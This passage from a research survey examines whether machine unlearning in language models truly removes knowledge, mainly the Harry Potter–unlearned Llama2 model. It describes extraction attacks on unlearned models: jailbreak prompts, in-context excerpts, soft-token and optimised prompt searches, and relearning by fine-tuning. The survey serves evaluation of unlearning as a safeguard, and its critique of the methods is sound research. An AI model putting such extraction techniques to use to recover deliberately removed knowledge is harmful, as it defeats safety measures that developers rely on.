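This is extrapolation too, but it starts from a model that has already forgotten, so it needs no reinforced model. On TOFU, it improved the trade-off between forget quality and model utility in most cases on the smaller forget sets. On the 10% set, it helped three of the four methods it was added to only slightly, and the fourth not at all. Wang and colleagues attribute these weak results to the poor quality of the original steps. With plain gradient ascent, forget quality rose and then fell as α increased. They suspect over-forgetting caused the fall.

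DUSK penalises a method for removing facts near the forget set, while UIPE removes such facts on purpose. A longer step along the same line can't satisfy both, because it weakens every fact in proportion to how closely the fact's direction matches that line. It therefore can't separate John's insulin prescription, which perhaps should be removed, from the general fact that insulin treats diabetes, which should stay.

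The usual standard, a model retrained without the forget set, doesn't settle the matter either. If the forget set contains only the diagnosis, the retrained model would still have seen the prescription and could infer the diabetes from it. UIPE forgets too much by this standard, though it may come closer to what John wants.

Well-connected facts may also survive one method and not another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they are connected to other facts in a model. Before unlearning, better-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the Harry Potter method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. The paper suggests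 that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent disturbs those weights repeatedly. Subtracting a reinforced model's weights might have the same effect, because its direction is similar to that of tempered gradient ascent, but the paper didn't test it.

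## How much of the knowledge remains?

Most of the direct evidence about residual knowledge concerns one model, a version of Llama2-7b-chat that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget Harry Potter and Microsoft released in 2023. They used their full procedure, including both the reinforced model and the name replacement, and other researchers can download and examine the result. Researchers have looked much less closely at models made by subtracting weights, and the main studies of how forgotten knowledge returns mostly concern other unlearning methods.

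### Eight tests of the released model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) first repeated the familiarity test in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The released model scored about 0.09, 77% below the original model, so the original must have scored about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a drop of about 98%, from 0.290 to 0.007. Lynch and colleagues used the same grading instructions but may have used a different version of GPT-4 as the judge, which could explain part of the difference.

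Those instructions can produce many false alarms, at least with a weaker judge. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, tried them with GPT-4o mini on 50 questions about the series, and only 28% of the answers it flagged showed knowledge of the books. False alarms raise the scores of both models, so the true drop may be larger than 77%.

Lynch and colleagues then tried four ways of bringing the knowledge back:

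- Translating the prompts into Spanish or Russian lowered both models' scores.
- Two jailbreak prompts raised the released model's score modestly.
- Putting the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series in the prompt also raised its score and narrowed the gap to the original.
- Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the series, brought its score close to the original model's usual score.

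The released model still scored below the original whenever both had the same treatment, so by this measure the unlearning held up fairly well.

The last two tests also give the model new information about the books. Even a model that had never seen the series would become more familiar with it after training on 8,000 sentences, and Lynch and colleagues did not test one for comparison. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that the excerpts directly answer some of the test prompts, such as who Harry's friends are.

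Researchers disagree about whether the forgetting carries over to Russian. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked the released model in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are, and it identified all three. They cite Lynch and colleagues for the same observation, but that group concluded that the forgetting did carry over to other languages. Both findings can be true, because a model with a low average score can still answer a few easy questions correctly.

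The seventh test compared unlearning with instructing the original model to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, which takes much less compute. The instruction lowered the model's familiarity score, but not as far as unlearning did in the released model.

Unlearning also did damage that Eldan and Russinovich's seven benchmarks could not detect. Lynch and colleagues measured familiarity with English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films, using 45 to 50 prompts for each. The released model scored lower than the original on four of the five subjects. A developer may want the model to lose knowledge about the films, but English mythology was not part of the target.

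### Knowing an answer without using the words

Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score particularly favors this unlearning method. The score depends on whether names and details from the books appear in the model's text, and the method trains the model to write something else in those places. A model can therefore score well on forgetting by avoiding those words, whatever else it has retained.

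The test for this used 1,239 trivia questions built with GPT-4. When the models answered in a sentence and GPT-4 marked the answers, the released model did better than the original. When the models instead chose between two answers by giving the letter A or B, the gap between them was much smaller than for familiarity.

Choosing a letter doesn't require any word from the books, which may explain the second result. This explains the first result less well, because many correct short answers must contain such a word. The format of the questions may also matter, since Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to forget mainly by continuing prose, whereas trivia questions call for an answer.

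Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, noticed a similar dependence on format. When they used Llama 2's chat format, rewording the questions by hand was enough to get all the information they were looking for from the released model. They suspect that the unlearning had fitted the model too closely to one prompt layout. This was an informal observation, and they don't report how many questions they reworded.

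A model can avoid a word without losing the knowledge behind it. Suppose that, when asked for Harry's best friend, the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 12, "Draco" 6 and "Tom" 5, and that unlearning lowers both names from the books by 8. "Ron" falls to 4 and "Draco" to −2, while "Tom" stays at 5. The model now answers "Tom", which shows no familiarity with the series. But "Ron" is still about 400 times as likely as "Draco", as before, so a test that compares these two names would show that the knowledge is intact.

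Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the probabilities of true and false answers to Harry Potter questions. Unlearning made the true answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than the false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two groups gave a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for the original model and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the released one. If both tests used the same questions, the gap had narrowed but was still far too large to be due to chance.

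Some of the remaining gap may not be residual knowledge, because true answers may fit their questions better than false ones even for a reader who has never opened the books. The size of this effect could be measured with a model retrained without the Harry Potter books, but no such version of Llama 2 exists.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the model by training probes, simple classifiers meant to pick out the correct answer from the model's internal activations. For the easy questions, whose wrong answers were less plausible, the probes worked equally well on both models. For the hard questions, probes trained on labelled answers did a little worse on the released model. Probes trained without labels were erratic and barely matched the models' own answers on the hard questions.

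Probes trained on labelled answers can learn to recognise plausible answers as well as correct ones, so their accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model contains knowledge of the books. Comparing the two models is more informative. On easy questions, the activations held about as much usable information after unlearning as before, even though unlearning had greatly changed what the model wrote.

### What can an optimised prompt prove?

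Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran an automatic search for prompts that would make the models answer. They report that it drew out 57% of the correct Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the released one, without using any information about those answers. If so, most of what the search could extract before unlearning was still available afterwards. However, the chart they cite for these percentages is captioned as the share of Harry Potter texts that are compressible. That is a different test, so it isn't clear which one the figures describe.

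The compression test looks for the shortest prompt x* that makes the model produce a given text y word for word. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in x*)

If a four-token prompt is enough to produce a 20-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised when this ratio is above 1, reasoning that the missing information must then come from the model's weights. By this test, the released model had memorised nearly as much Harry Potter text as the original model.

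The same test showed that, after gradient ascent, Phi-1.5 still remembered some of the TOFU answers it was meant to forget. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of them exactly, but a considerable share remained compressible.

A search that is given the target text might find a way to make any model produce it, whether or not the model ever learned it. Chen and colleagues showed that this is a serious problem for soft-token attacks. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a soft-token attack, the attacker chooses such lists freely, so they need not match any real word. Earlier researchers had taken the success of these attacks as evidence that unlearned models still contained the forgotten text.

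Chen and colleagues ran the attack on Llama 2 with TOFU's fictitious authors. On average, they needed 3.07 soft tokens to get an answer from a model that had never been trained on TOFU, and 2.95 from one that had. After unlearning with each of seven methods, the average was between 3.06 and 3.40, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could also make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400.

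A rough count of bits helps explain this. A string of 150 characters, each drawn at random from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits. An embedding in Llama2-7b consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. One soft token therefore has more than enough room to encode the whole string, and the model only has to decode it. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 15 bits.

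This undermines soft-token attacks as a test of unlearning, including Chen and colleagues' own attack on the released Harry Potter model. That attack needed about 4 to 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format. Chen and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned about Harry Potter, so the evidence against the attack comes from TOFU and the random strings.

The critique does not affect the trivia scores, the probes or the comparison of true and false answers, because none of these involves optimising an input to produce a known text. It also does not affect the informal finding about reworded questions. The elicitation result is unaffected too, if the search really used no information about the correct answers.

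The compression test is more exposed, since it does search for an input that produces a known text. But it can use only ordinary tokens, and a short prompt can't encode a longer random string. This limit isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself, because English is much more predictable than random text. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tried the test on news sentences published after their models' training. They never found a prompt shorter than its target, but nearly half of a set of famous quotations were compressible.

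These controls support the compression result, but they were run on Pythia, a different family of models. Chen and colleagues leave open whether attacks with ordinary tokens are suitable for auditing unlearning. The test also mainly detects exact wording. When Schwarzschild and colleagues paraphrased the famous quotations, the compressible share fell from 47% to 11%. Compressible passages from the novels are therefore stronger evidence that the model has memorised the text than that it still knows the plot.

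### Other versions of the blend

For *MUSE*, Lee and colleagues had a retrained model, which the tests of the released model lack. They evaluated two blends on the Harry Potter books: a plain task vector and their reduced version of the Harry Potter method, which only subtracts the reinforced model's probabilities during generation.

| | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Retained knowledge | Privacy leakage |
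|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities subtracted | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | −57.5 |

Subtracting probabilities made the model recite far less, but it kept most of its factual knowledge. Similarly, the released model rarely volunteered details from the books but could still answer trivia questions. After subtraction, the model's factual score was 55.7, compared with 28.9 for the model retrained without the books. The 26.8-point difference, nearly half of the remaining score, is probably residual knowledge.

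The positive leakage score shows that the text of the books had also become suspiciously unfamiliar to the model. A model can thus forget the wording too strongly while retaining the facts. The same method had a leakage score of 109.6 on the news articles. A positive score means too much forgetting by Lee and colleagues' own definition, although they label this result too little forgetting.

Subtracting the task vector changed almost nothing. On the books, the 95% confidence intervals for factual memory before and after subtraction overlap widely, and on the news articles the memory scores hardly changed either. The results don't support the introduction's claims that task vectors are among the methods that are "especially effective" at removing memorisation, or that they sharply reduce utility.

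Lee and colleagues list a blend strength of 512 for the task vector on both sets of text, which is hard to interpret because their formula for task vectors has no blend strength. Multiplying an ordinary fine-tuning change by 512 should ruin a model, yet this one barely changed. Either the reinforced model's weights had hardly moved or the 512 refers to something else. These results are therefore weak evidence against subtracting weights in general, especially as Rezaei and colleagues' task vector cut recitation of the same books by almost three-quarters.

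MUSE also tests larger forget sets and repeated deletion requests, but the published results for these tests cover only gradient ascent, the bounded method of Zhang and colleagues, and variants of the two. They don't show how either blend would perform.

To and Le tested both approaches on 251 prompts. For each prompt, they searched for a short addition, made only of ordinary tokens, that would make the unlearned model mention something from Harry Potter. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one correct reference to the series, before and after the search.

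| | Original model, no search | Harry Potter method, before | After | Task vector, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

The 0.04 is probably a misprint for 0.4, because one prompt out of 251 is 0.4%. To and Le interpret the increases as a sign that unlearning had concealed the knowledge instead of removing it. This seems likely for the two larger Llama models, because the search found references to the books for more than half the prompts, and a model could hardly produce those by chance.

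It is much less clear how much knowledge remained. The search steers the model towards a reply with a magical theme and stops as soon as a judge finds a reference, so each prompt gets many chances to produce one. To and Le did not run the search on the original models. Four of the rates after the search are higher than the original model's rate without it, which suggests that the search would also draw more references from a model that had never unlearned anything.

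OPT-2.7B gives a rough idea of what the search can find when a model shows no knowledge to begin with. The original model made no correct references, yet the search obtained some for 5.2% of the prompts after unlearning. The 8.4% for Llama2-7B is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Llama2-7B is also the closest in size and type to the model Microsoft released, although To and Le's main text doesn't explain whether their version of the Harry Potter method used name replacement, a reinforced model or both.

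The low rates for task vectors on the two smaller models are also weak evidence of forgetting, because the subtraction damaged both models so badly that they could output little information about any subject. Llama2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.6 to 1,867, and OPT-2.7B's rose from 14.3 to 1,482.

On Llama2-13B, by contrast, the task vector left both the average benchmark score and the main forgetting score identical to the original model's to four decimal places. These scores suggest that the model barely changed, which would explain why the search found so much. But without the search, the unlearned model was less than half as likely as the original to mention the books, so the figures are difficult to reconcile. The comparison supports the claim that subtracted models can leak a great deal, but it is poor evidence that task vectors hide knowledge worse than the Harry Potter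 method does.

### Does the knowledge return with further training?

An attacker may be able to restore what an unlearned model has forgotten by fine-tuning it. Such recovery is evidence that the knowledge remained in the model only if the new training text doesn't contain the answers. Hu and colleagues designed their experiments to meet this condition, but Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning test did not meet it.

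One of these experiments used the 2023 approach. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then trained it to forget them using alternative labels made by Eldan and Russinovich's method. They don't specify in the main text whether making the labels involved a reinforced model. They then removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the forget set and fine-tuned the unlearned model on a sample of what remained, aiming to make it produce the name "Hermione Granger" again.

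This recovered the name more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief. The new training text did not contain the name, so the model must have retained it through the brief unlearning. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover, but it is unclear whether a longer run would have removed the name or only hidden it better.

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation based on pairs of words that often occur together. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it forget the pair. They then trained it on text that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark" after it. The longest relearning run restored the pair in 100% of test cases when the original data contained seven repetitions of it, 23% when it contained three, and 0% when it contained one.

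On this account, unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the link between the words in place. Eldan and Russinovich tried to break such links by keeping "Harry" in the input and replacing only the labels. The Hermione experiment suggests that a short run of their training doesn't fully break them.

The other experiments by Hu and colleagues did not blend two models. In one, they made a Llama 2 model memorise a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent and related methods to make it forget the passage. Training on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, without any text from the passage, brought back much of the original wording. In another, they used gradient ascent to make a model forget what it knew about hazardous subjects, which lowered the average score of its answers to 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on general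 public information raised the average to 6.2.

These results seemed to suggest that text on a related topic revives the forgotten knowledge, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which closely related text had appeared to restore more knowledge than loosely related or unrelated text. The sets of text differed in size, so a fixed number of passes gave some models more training steps than others. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery could peak earlier.

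When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as related text. Their recovery score measures overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the increase may come from models regaining fluency that unlearning had damaged.

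Their next experiment, on TOFU, largely avoids that problem because it counts only exact full names. After making a Llama 2 model forget ten fictitious authors, they tried to recover the authors' names with two kinds of text. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors, in wording close to that of the forgotten questions. To measure the resemblance in form, they used

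similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

Training on similarly worded questions about other people restored the forgotten names much more readily than training on other questions about the same authors. The similarly worded questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on similarly worded questions brought names back, while training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing.

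Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's hidden states, the activations it computes while reading. The similarly worded questions produced states much closer to those of the forgotten questions. Training on them also moved the weights in a direction similar to the one training on the forgotten answers would have. Unlearning may therefore have suppressed a particular form of reply, which training on other names then restored.

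They tested gradient ascent, the bounded method of Zhang and colleagues, and SCRUB, another method that trains the model directly on the forget set. None of these uses a reinforced model. As a remedy, they propose rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which made the names harder to recover and sped up the forgetting. ULD's assistant model also depended on reworded text, but that result doesn't show whether rewording would prevent relearning after a subtraction.

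The most direct evidence on subtraction in the weights is Huang and colleagues' test of their own method, MOX, in which further training recovered about 70% of the lost score on hazardous knowledge. SHIFT did better in Luong and Chen's test, where relearning raised its score about as little as it raised the retrained model's. The new text in that test had the same form as the target text but was about different authors. Yoon and colleagues found gradient ascent most fragile under similar conditions.
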